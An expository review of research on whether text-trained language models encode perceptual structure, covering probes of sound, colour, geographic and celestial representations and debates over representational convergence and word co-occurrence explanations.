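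*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's poor ratings can be repaired. The ratings for sight from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although the model can take images as input. Wu and colleagues trained it on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on a separate set of 1,572. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among the words rose from 0.19 before training to 0.72 afterwards. The original model rated "shouter" about the same on every scale, while the trained one gave it high ratings for hearing and for the mouth.

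Training a model on ratings of some words can only teach it how people use the scale, so it must already have information about how much other words have to do with hearing. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings, from 0.19 to 0.58, so it hadn't just learned to associate numbers with certain spellings. But when Wu and colleagues trained it on similar information in the form of questions and answers, its ratings for hearing didn't improve. We would expect a person who had come to understand how much shouting has to do with sound to be able to use that knowledge in both formats.

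### What a correct answer can come from

Suppose a model writes that a piccolo sounds higher than a tuba. It may have stored that statement, or it may have combined two other facts, that a tuba is much bigger and that bigger instruments tend to sound lower. Or it may represent each instrument's position on a scale of pitch and have compared the two positions. The reply is the same in all three cases. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't show which process produced it, because the model can write a good explanation about the length of the tubes in any of these cases.

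Unfamiliar comparisons help rule out the possibility that a model is repeating stored sentences. 86 instruments give 86 × 85 / 2 = 3,655 pairs, slightly more than the number of pitch questions in AuditoryBench++, and 1,000 everyday sounds give 499,500. Nobody has written down the answer for more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, so a model that got most of them right, whatever the wording and whichever sound came first, couldn't be relying on stored sentences. It would only need a rough value for each sound, and if it used such values, its answers should also be consistent with each other.

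Such a model would have a usable scale of pitch, which is more than an ability to repeat what people say. But the scale might contain only what Mary could have copied from reference books into a notebook. A stronger test would use comparisons that no single fact settles, such as whether a grasshopper warbler sounds more like a freewheeling bicycle or a boiling kettle, provided that most listeners agree on the answer. A clever reader who had never heard any of them could still work it out from text, because field guides compare the song to a fishing reel, and reels and freewheels both contain a ratchet that clicks. A good score is more informative when the questions are harder to answer this way, but the answers alone can never rule out that the model worked them out from text.

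Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model can have information that its replies don't reveal. Qwen2.5 appeared to have no information about which instruments are higher until Ok and colleagues trained it on questions about other objects, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings were poor until Wu and colleagues showed it how people rate. To find out what information a model has without relying on its replies, researchers have to examine the vectors it computes while it reads.

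## Looking for sounds inside text-trained models

Researchers can compare a text-trained model's vectors for the names of sounds with an audio encoder's vectors for recordings of those sounds. If the same sounds lie close together in both sets, the model has learned something from text that matches the recordings. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this comparison. The first trained a probe to match names to recordings, and the second prompted language models to imagine hearing what a caption described.

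### Matching names to recordings

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, used a public collection of about 50,000 sound clips, each labelled with the kind of sound it contains. They chose the 100 most common classes, such as "bass guitar", "fireworks" and "female speech", and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave a language model the phrase "the sound of" followed by the name of a class, and averaged the model's vectors for the tokens of the name.
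2. They ran the clips through an audio encoder, which turned each one into a vector.
3. They picked 70 classes at random and trained a probe to bring the vectors for each name and its clips together.
4. They played the probe clips from the other 30 classes and checked which of 144 names came closest to each clip.
5. They repeated this with five random divisions of the classes and averaged the results.

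The two kinds of vector can't be compared directly, because they differ in length and their dimensions don't correspond. The probe therefore consists of two linear maps, W₁ for names and W₂ for clips, which convert both into vectors of the same length. If t is the vector for a name and a is the vector for a clip, their similarity is the cosine

sim(t, a) = (W₁t · W₂a) / (|W₁t| |W₂a|).

Training adjusts the maps to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over the training classes:

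−sim(t, a) / τ + log Σ exp(sim(t, a′) / τ).

The first term falls as a name moves towards a clip of its own sound, and the second falls as the name moves away from a′, the clips of other sounds. The constant τ controls how much weight the closest mismatched clips get.

The fourth step is the important one. The probe never learned where "harp" belongs, so it can match the word to a harp recording only if harps relate to the training sounds in similar ways in both sets of vectors. Newman's objection, that we learn almost nothing from a match of structure alone, is weaker here because the recordings determine which relations count.

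Ngo and Kim counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the three closest. Random guessing would be correct 2.08 per cent of the time (3/144). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four audio encoders. The last column gives the results of a control task, in which they shuffled the text vectors so that "harp" might have the vector for "thunder".

| Audio encoder | What it learned from | Average of ten language models | GPT-2 XL | GloVe | GPT-2 XL, shuffled |
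|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Recordings | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| AudioMAE-FT | Recordings, then labels | 11 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| PaSST | Images, then labelled recordings | 20 | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| PANN | Labelled recordings | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in the main text lists AudioMAE at 11 per cent and AudioMAE-FT at 8, but the two rows seem to be swapped, since the appendix and the discussion both have AudioMAE-FT ahead.

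The best result, 25 per cent, came from GPT-2 XL, a text-trained model from 2019. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023, scored 24 per cent. Within a model family, larger models nearly always did better than smaller ones. The shuffled vectors scored about the same as guessing, so the probe can't produce these results without the right names.

With GPT-2 XL, the right name came first only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent by chance. In one division of the classes, the correct name was among the top three for 91 per cent of bass-drum clips but came first for only 2 per cent. The closest training classes were "drum kit" and "snare drum". The probe had learned its training classes almost perfectly, so it probably ranked "bass drum" third, behind those two.

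Ngo and Kim also tried two other probes with PaSST. A more flexible one, which could bend the space as well as stretch it, scored 16 per cent on average, lower than the linear probe's 20. After both sets of vectors were reduced to the same number of dimensions, the other probe could only rotate or reflect one set to fit the other, and it scored 17 per cent. Since rotations and reflections don't change distances, the two sets must already have had partly similar shapes.

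### Instruments or the sound of instruments

GloVe's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have learned to represent sounds. GloVe, from 2014, is a fixed list with one vector per word, which its developers computed from counts of how often words occur near each other. Its vector for "harp" reflects everything people write about harps and does not depend on the phrase "the sound of". Even so, GloVe reached 21 per cent with PaSST, and a version trained on less text reached 20. Both beat the smallest GPT-2, at 15 per cent, and BERT, a 2018 Google model, at 16. GPT-2 XL's lead of four or five points over the two GloVe versions is small, given that its score has a standard error of three.

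For a network to count as having a model of something, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that a simple function work better on the network's internal activations than on its input. GPT-2 XL barely meets this requirement, because word counts alone provide most of what the probe found. This weakens the claim that the network built a model of sound, but not the claim that text contains information matching the recordings. However, that information may not be about sound.

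The probe may detect only what kind of thing makes the sound. People write about harps and pianos in similar ways because both are instruments, and recordings of the two also resemble each other. Suppose a probe could detect that a clip contained an instrument but nothing else about it. If the list had 12 instruments, three random picks from them would include the right one 25 per cent of the time (3/12), which is GPT-2 XL's score.

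Shared words in the class names may also help the probe. Ngo and Kim averaged the vectors for all the tokens of a name, so "female speech" and "male speech" have similar vectors partly because they share a word. Female speech was GPT-2 XL's best class with three of the encoders, and bass guitar and bass drum also did well. The same overlap can mislead the probe. In one test with PANN, it identified none of the wind clips. The closest name to "wind" was "wind instrument", while the closest recordings to wind were of ticking, sawing and hissing.

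The probe generalised to new classes, so it had not simply memorised pairs of names and sounds. The control task also rules out the possibility that some general property of the vectors produces high scores with any pairing. But shuffling all the names destroys information about categories and shared words along with any information about sound. A better control would shuffle names only within a category, so that "harp" might get the vector for "trumpet" but never the one for "thunder". If the score stayed at 25 per cent, the probe would be detecting categories.

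A few results suggest that the probe detects more than this. With AudioMAE, the names closest to "fireworks" were "thunder" and "gunshot", and the recordings closest to those of fireworks were also of thunder and gunshots. All three are loud bangs, although thunder is weather and a gunshot comes from a weapon. With PaSST, "dishes" was close to "keys jangling" in both sets of vectors. However, these neighbours may be partly due to the trained maps, because the names closest to "bass guitar" changed with the audio encoder. People also compare fireworks to gunfire in writing, though such comparisons are one way text could convey a sound.

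The choice of encoder matters for the same reason. PaSST learned to sort recordings into classes that people had defined. Its final training used the same collection of clips as the test, so it had probably already been trained on the 30 test classes, although the probe had not. Its vectors may match the language models' so well because both reflect human categories. AudioMAE learned without labels, by filling in missing parts of sonograms, so its average of 8 per cent, almost four times chance, is better evidence about sound. Ngo and Kim point out that even AudioMAE isn't fully independent of language, because its training recordings contained a lot of human speech.

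The study provides little evidence about birdsong. Ngo and Kim found that instruments and human voices did best, and they don't discuss birds separately. The only birdlike class in their detailed analysis of GPT-2 XL is "chirp", which is one of the three sounds closest to a harp, again using PANN. Recognising a yellowhammer would require much finer distinctions. A probe that places a bass drum among the drums would presumably place a yellowhammer among the small birds without identifying the species.

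### Asking a model to imagine hearing

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested newer models without training a probe. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and learned only from text. They took 975 captioned recordings from each of two collections. The language model received the caption, and BEATs, an encoder that had learned from unlabeled recordings, received the recording.

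With no maps to connect the two kinds of vector, Wang and colleagues compared them through their neighbours. For each item i, they found the k items with the closest vectors in the language model, N(i), and the k closest in the encoder, N′(i). Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. For n items it is

alignment = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

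Here is an invented example with five sounds and k = 2:

| Sound | Closest in the language model | Closest in the audio encoder | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder | Fireworks, wren | Fireworks, yellowhammer | 1/2 |
| Yellowhammer | Goldcrest, wren | Wren, goldcrest | 1 |
| Goldcrest | Yellowhammer, wren | Wren, yellowhammer | 1 |
| Fireworks | Thunder, wren | Thunder, yellowhammer | 1/2 |
| Wren | Yellowhammer, goldcrest | Yellowhammer, goldcrest | 1 |

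The alignment is (1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, but even unrelated vectors would score 0.5 on average. Each sound has only four possible neighbours, so a neighbour from one list has a 2/4 chance of being in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score for unrelated vectors is k/(n − 1) in general. For 975 clips and k = 10, this is 10/974, or about 0.01.

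The example also shows that a system can score high without making fine distinctions. With only three birds, any system that separates birds from bangs will make each bird's two neighbours the other two birds, even if it doesn't capture which bird has the thinnest song.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3 a caption with either a sensory prompt, in which they asked it to imagine what it would be like to see or hear the scene, or a neutral prompt, which mentioned neither sense. The model then generated a continuation, usually 128 tokens long, and they averaged the model's vectors over all the layers and all the tokens of the continuation. They call this average a generative representation, to distinguish it from the usual average of the vectors computed while the model processes the prompt and caption.

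Letting the model write raised its alignment with the encoders even after the neutral prompt. With the largest Qwen3, the prompt to hear raised alignment with BEATs further and lowered it with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. The prompt to see had the opposite effect. The difference appeared in every layer, not just the last ones before the model outputs a word. Tests with other language models, encoders and captions gave similar results.

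Alignment generally rose with answer length up to 256 tokens but could fall at 512, when the text tended to go off topic. In the first 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request. At 256 tokens, even the prompt to see improved alignment with BEATs compared with the neutral prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because many sounds have visible sources, such as a barking dog.

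Larger models matched the encoders better when the prompt named the right sense. They also separated seeing from hearing more clearly. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the average "see" vector and the average "hear" vector, then checked where individual vectors fell along it. For captions of recordings, a randomly chosen "see" vector lay further towards the seeing end than a randomly chosen "hear" vector 98 per cent of the time with the 4-billion-parameter model, and almost always with the largest. This separation isn't surprising, since the model writes about different things after each prompt.

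In the smaller models, vectors from the neutral prompt were closer to those from the prompt to see, even when the caption described a sound. As with Qwen2.5's comparisons of pitch, the models may have had information about sounds but used little of it without a cue in the input.

### What the prompt does for images

The visual results are easier to follow because Wang and colleagues print examples. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. After the neutral prompt, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's closest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When prompted to see, the model described rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other dishes, as they were for the image encoder. The prompt to see had the opposite effect on other captions. With a caption about a map of Mars that contained the name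 "Suess", it led the model to speculate about Narnia and Dr Seuss.

Wang and colleagues also had a second model describe pictures in words, then gave Qwen3 the descriptions with yes-or-no questions about the pictures. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent, about 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. In one printed example, the description was of skaters on a frozen river, and the question was whether the work was a painting. With this prompt, Qwen3 cited the Dutch artist Hendrick Avercamp's paintings of such scenes and correctly answered yes. This answer came from a fact about art history, and the model could have produced it without representing what the painting looks like.

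In a further test, Qwen3 rewrote captions as single sentences about how a scene looked or sounded, and an image generator drew pictures from them. The sentences about looks produced pictures closer to the originals, as we would expect, because a sentence about sounds gives the generator less to draw. For a fishing boat in a small harbour, Qwen3 added creaking ropes, distant seagulls and waves lapping against a wooden dock. The original caption said the dock was made of concrete blocks, so the model had apparently described a typical harbour instead of the one it was given.

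### A representation of sound or a longer description

The prompt to hear may bring out a representation of sound that the model already had, or it may just make the model write a fuller description. The method makes these hard to separate because the generative representation is an average over the text the model has just written. If that text mentions creaking, rumbling and splashing, the representation will reflect those words.

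Results from the usual method of averaging suggest that alignment with the audio encoder comes mostly from the description the model writes. Sensory prompts lowered alignment until the model began to write. If the word "hear" switched on a representation of sound, we might expect the caption's vectors to move towards the audio encoder's immediately, since the model reads the instruction before the caption. "Imagine what it would be like to see" also worked much better than "they imagined seeing", so mentioning the sense is not enough if the model isn't told to describe anything.

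In another experiment, the largest Qwen3 model wrote descriptions after a prompt for either sight or sound, then rewrote them for the other sense. Rewriting from sight to sound made the model's representations more similar to those of the audio encoders and less similar to those of the image encoders, while rewriting from sound to sight did the opposite. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensory prompts cause the change in the model's representations. That seems right, but the prompts have this effect through the words the model writes, since changing those words was enough to reverse it.

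A comparison between models suggests the same thing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an audio encoder called Dasheng, using vectors from existing captions rather than from text the models had written. Stronger language models matched the encoder no better than weaker ones. Larger models did match better in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but they had written something first, and may simply have written better descriptions of sounds. However, the two studies used different models, encoders and recordings, and Koepke and colleagues suggest that their captions may have been too short to show an improvement.

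The model received a caption and no recording, so anything it added about the sound came from what it had learned from text. Those additions had to suit the scene to bring the model's neighbours closer to the encoder's. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding ten random visual words to image captions. Alignment fell, and it fell further when the random words replaced the captions. They didn't test words for sounds, but there is little reason to expect a different result.

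The prompt to see is a stricter control because it also produces a relevant description of the same length. With 128 tokens, it lowered alignment with BEATs compared with the neutral prompt, while the prompt to hear raised it. So extra detail raises alignment only if it is about sound.

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3 rewrite its descriptions without words for sights, sounds and other sensations. Alignment with both encoders fell sharply, and they concluded that sensory language was necessary. Their example suggests that the rewriting lost some of the meaning, although they say it was preserved. The original describes a baseball batter, a catcher in a helmet and chest protector, and an umpire. The rewrite describes three individuals "waiting for an action to occur", one of them behind "a designated area". A reader could no longer tell that one of them was a catcher, or infer what he would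 sound like. The fall in alignment may therefore be partly due to the loss of ordinary facts about the scene.

These experiments are good evidence that Qwen3 can infer which sounds belong to a scene and that its vectors then reflect those sounds. A person deaf from birth could make the same inferences from reading. If she wrote a paragraph about each of the 975 captions and a librarian grouped the paragraphs by subject, the groups would partly match those of an audio encoder. She would know a good deal about the sounds, but we wouldn't conclude that she had imagined them.

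The alignment also seems to reflect the kind of sound more than its acoustic details. Qwen3 matched BEATs less well than it matched DINOv2. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs picks up rhythm, timbre and frequency, which are harder to put into words than objects are. A version of BEATs trained further on human labels matched Qwen3 much better, just as PaSST and AudioMAE-FT did in Ngo and Kim's experiment.

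### Whether all models converge

In 2024, Isola and Cheung had joined Minyoung Huh and one other colleague in proposing a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on the same model of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The reasoning is that all these data come from the same world. A yellowhammer's song gives rise to both recordings and descriptions in field guides, so a network that models either well enough should come to represent the song itself. If this is right, text-trained models should arrange birdsongs the way the audio encoder does, without needing any recordings.

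The evidence was mainly about images. Huh and colleagues compared language models with image encoders on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that more capable language models had internal representations more similar to the encoders'. Several studies from 2026 have re-examined this result.

Gröger and colleagues point out that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is nothing to find. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a deeper network gets more chances at a lucky one. To correct for this, they shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and q is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

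(s − q) / (1 − q),

or zero if s is below q. A real score of 0.30 with q = 0.20 would become 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language models and image encoders. One measure, linear CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They tested images and video but not sound.

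Other studies disagree about how to interpret these measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ not only in scale but also in what they compare, which is the identity of neighbours for one and distances for the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the criterion for a match, and reports that for Meta's LLaMA-1 models the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with each other, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. High similarity can evidently come from a network's design, before any training.

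Koepke and colleagues' criticism is the most damaging because it also applies to the neighbour measure that held up after the correction. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be any pictures with vehicles in them, because the set contains nothing closer. When a larger set offers closer matches, the models choose different ones. An image encoder picks a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

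Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding up to 15 million pictures, while still searching for the neighbours of only the original 1,024. Alignment at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score expected by chance fell even faster, to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, but the two lists of neighbours rarely overlap. Pairs of image encoders and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't by itself make agreement impossible. When k was set to 1 per cent of the collection's size, agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

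They found the same pattern with sound, in a smaller experiment with up to 100,000 recordings. Agreement on the ten closest neighbours fell as the collection grew, but agreement on the closest 1 per cent did not. Wang and colleagues' tests used 975 recordings, where ten neighbours are about 1 per cent, so their scores also measure broad agreement. A language model could score well by putting birds near birds and engines near engines. In a collection of 100,000 birdsongs, the audio encoder might place a yellowhammer next to another with the same opening phrase, while the language model might place the yellowhammer's caption next to one about another bird on a hedge.

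Better captions only partly close the gap. When Koepke and colleagues used detailed descriptions of pictures, agreement rose but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, agreement reached 51 to 58 per cent of that between two image encoders. The descriptions came from a model that took the pictures as input, so they contained information that Qwen3 didn't have when it described an imagined scene. Koepke and colleagues didn't repeat the test with long descriptions of recordings, so their results don't show whether more words help as much with sounds.

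Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, offer an explanation for the agreement that does exist. Many encoders learn by producing similar vectors for two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph. The alterations remove details specific to one medium but keep what the item is about. Mashiah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two encoders that learn to do this well enough must arrange their vectors similarly, even if one learned only from text and the other only from images. They also found that text models trained this way matched an image encoder better than models of similar size that predict the next token, as GPT-2 and Qwen3 do.

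On this account, an encoder comes to resemble a language model partly by discarding information specific to its own medium. For a recording, this could include the exact timing and tone of the notes. An audio encoder without those details might represent a clip of a small bird singing in a hedge much as a text-trained model represents a description of the scene, but be unable to help distinguish a yellowhammer from a pine bunting.

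## Colours, positions and scenes inside text-trained models

In the experiments with recordings, the only standard for which sounds are alike was an audio encoder's vectors. Sight is easier to test because colour scientists have an agreed measure of how different two colours look, and places have coordinates. Researchers can compare a language model's vectors with these known values.

### Colour names and perceived colour

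The measure for colour is CIELAB, a colour space in which every colour has three numbers: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. In the simplest version, the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance

ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²).

The designers of CIELAB chose its scales so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. Under controlled conditions, the smallest distance people can notice is about 2.3.

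In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared this space with text-trained models' vectors for 18 single-word colour names. Distances between colours correlated modestly with distances between their names' vectors, with rank correlations from 0.13 to 0.33 across the models' best layers. They also trained a linear map between the vectors and the colours, which scored about 0.75 higher with the real pairing than with scrambled ones. But vectors built from plain counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well, at 0.70 to 0.72.

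*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) extended the comparison to longer descriptions. The match held for single-word names but weakened considerably when people described a colour in subjective or abstract terms.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo later ran a more detailed test in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), using five text-trained models and one that also takes images. Some of the colour descriptions came from a colour-naming study in ten languages and were mostly plain, such as "dark green". Others came from a website where people invent names for colours, such as "garden's darkest night".

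For every pair of colours, they calculated the distance between the model's two vectors and the distance in CIELAB. They turned each distance d into a similarity,

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. This gave them one table of similarities for the model and another for perceived colour. They subtracted the averages from both tables, rescaled them, multiplied the matching entries and added up the products. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if someone has shuffled the colours. To compare two languages, they applied the same calculation to the model's tables for the same colours described in each.

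The match with CIELAB was between 0.0 and 0.2, while the match between languages was between 0.15 and 0.7. So a model that places the English words "red" and "orange" close together tends to do the same with their Spanish equivalents, but neither arrangement closely follows how the colours look. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the geometry the models learn reflects how people name colours more than how they see them.

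The match with CIELAB also faded as the models processed the text. For the written descriptions, it peaked between layers 0 and 6, in models with 26 to 42 layers, although the abstract places the peak in the intermediate layers. In a comparison based on 122 plain English descriptions at a time, three of the five text-trained models peaked at layer 0, which holds the stored vector for each token before any processing. With the full sets of descriptions, about 80 per cent of the match had gone by the final layer. Most of what these models represent about perceived colour therefore seems to already be in the vectors for the separate words rather than being built up as they read. Later layers turn it into something more useful for predicting the next token.

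Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the model, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10.

Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify colours as warm or cool, and they emphasise an accuracy of 96.7 per cent for Mistral-7B. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The task is also easy to do from words alone, because many of the descriptions contain "green" or "orange", and a short list of colour words would sort those correctly. The paper says that probes do best where the match with CIELAB peaks, but the evidence for this is thin. Mistral-7B scored 96.7 per cent in layer 6, while its match with CIELAB peaked in layer 0. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and probe accuracy, 15 were statistically significant, and we would expect about six by chance.

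Loyola and colleagues leave open whether pictures improve the match with CIELAB. Their tables don't include that match for PaliGemma2, the model that takes images. Its agreement between languages fell from 0.56 in layer 0 to 0.34 in the last layer, much like that of the text-trained models. Other studies suggest that training on images helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people's judgments of which colours are alike. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), vision-language models picked colours for words, as players do in a board game. The models did well on "banana" and "pumpkin", but some chose green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby".

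### Whether the colour studies conflict

Most of the numbers in the first and last of these studies are compatible, although one reports that colour words match perceived colour and the other that they hardly do. Abdou and colleagues also found only a modest match when they compared distances directly. Loyola and colleagues' scores for basic colour terms look similar, although the two studies use different scales.

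The high score from 2021 came from the trained map, which tests whether someone could recover a colour from the model's vectors. For common colour names, they largely could. A direct comparison of distances tests whether perceived colour is the main thing that determines how the vectors are arranged, and it isn't. The vector for "red" also reflects that the word is an adjective and that people use it to describe wine, hair and political parties. The direct comparison counts all of this, while a trained map can ignore most of it and pick out whatever dimensions carry the colour.

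The studies disagree about how to describe the models' colour geometry. Loyola and colleagues call it linguistic because it follows from how people use colour words. Abdou and colleagues' earlier word counts also supported this, but people's use of colour words partly depends on how colours look, so the linguistic and perceptual descriptions overlap more than they seem to.

### Places and directions

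In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could connect direction words to a simple world. They wrote small grids as text, gave a model a few examples of what "left" meant in such a grid, and tested it on related words such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 handled several words it had seen no examples of. A model that has learned how direction words relate to each other may therefore need only a few examples to connect them to something new. Similarly, the reader with the upside-down pitch scale could correct it after hearing one high note and one low note with their names.

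Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the vector at the end of each name. They scored the predictions on places the probe hadn't trained on, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

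where y is the true coordinate, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places across the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. A more flexible probe was barely better on the world map and slightly worse on New York. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference, which suggests that it retrieves the location whenever the name appears in its input.

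Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could do well on this test even if the vectors contained nothing about location except a marker for each country. It could learn to predict about 46 degrees north for anything with the marker for France, and so draw a fairly good map that the model didn't have. To check this, they left out whole countries when training the probe, then measured the share of all places that it wrongly put closer to a target's true location than the target itself. With the largest model, this share rose from 7 per cent to 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since it might also have markers for larger regions.

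### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether seven open language models, none of which takes images, represent the positions of objects on the sphere of the sky. They used 188 objects (the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) and put each name into 25 unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". They reduced each model's vectors to the eight directions in which they varied most, then trained a linear probe on the positions of all the objects but one and used it to predict the position of the one left out.

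This worked well in six of the seven models. The best layer of each reached an R² between 0.65 and 0.85, with a typical error between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess. Most constellations extend about 10 to 15 degrees from their centre, so the best predictions put an object roughly in a neighbouring constellation.

The arrangement was a sphere rather than a flat chart. A flat chart puts some neighbouring stars at opposite edges, because astronomers' equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0 at one line in the sky. The vectors showed no sign of this jump. They matched the sky as people on Earth see it, where two stars can look close together although one is many times further away. They did not consistently reflect the stars' distances.

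However, leaving out one object at a time is a lenient test. When Betelgeuse is left out, its constellation, Orion, is still in the training set. A probe that could detect only which constellation a star belongs to would do well on the stars. It would not necessarily do well on the constellations themselves, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich say the successful models placed just as accurately. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a stricter test.

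The prompts may also have helped produce the sphere. To continue "the closest constellation to Orion is", a model has to prepare the names of Orion's neighbours. Objects with the same neighbours would then have similar vectors simply because the prompts about them have similar answers. Li and colleagues consider a world model uninteresting if a simple function could also recover it from the network's output, because the task then practically forces the network to have one. With prompts about other subjects, such as a star's age or who discovered it, the sphere almost disappeared from the eight main directions.

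A weak match inside a text-trained model is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only model in which the probe found no clear sphere, but when asked for coordinates and allowed to reason first, it placed more than 70 per cent of the objects it was asked about to within one degree.

### What word counts can explain

The deflationary explanation for these maps is word co-occurrence. Writers mention Lyon with other French places, French food and French politicians, so the model's vector for Lyon resembles its vectors for other French places, whether or not the model represents where France is.

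Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's places. GloVe represents a place only by the average of the fixed vectors for the words in its name. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places with the same name. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are text-trained language models. The table shows how well a linear probe located 5,984 places using vectors from each of these four models. The third column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries.

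| What the probe used | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Typical error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 |

Fixed vectors therefore produce much of the map. Some of the associations behind it have little to do with geography itself. In GloVe, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities. A probe that relied on spelling would be right about much of the world, but it would place the Falkland Islands, which use British spelling, too far east.

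A high score is also possible from knowing only each place's country. On nearly the same set of places, predicting the average position of each place's country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places would have.

Still, the language models encoded more than which country a place is in. Pythia's R² is about the same as that of the Wikipedia vectors, but its typical error is half as large. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that a linear function could predict from the country. A new probe on what was left ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz removed the finer detail that fixed word vectors could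 predict. This simple word-count model therefore misses some of Llama-2's geography, although a richer one might capture it too. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models have no internal model of the world.

It is a further question why word counts contain a map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, answer it with the months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are, so January and March are related in the same way as April and June. If we number the months from 0 to 11 and put the counts in a table, each row is the row above moved along by one place. Provided that neighbouring months appear together most often, the best two-dimensional summary of such a table, apart from the months' overall frequency,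 gives month m the coordinates

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)).

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove a more general result for word vectors and find that it also predicts the shapes in large language models.

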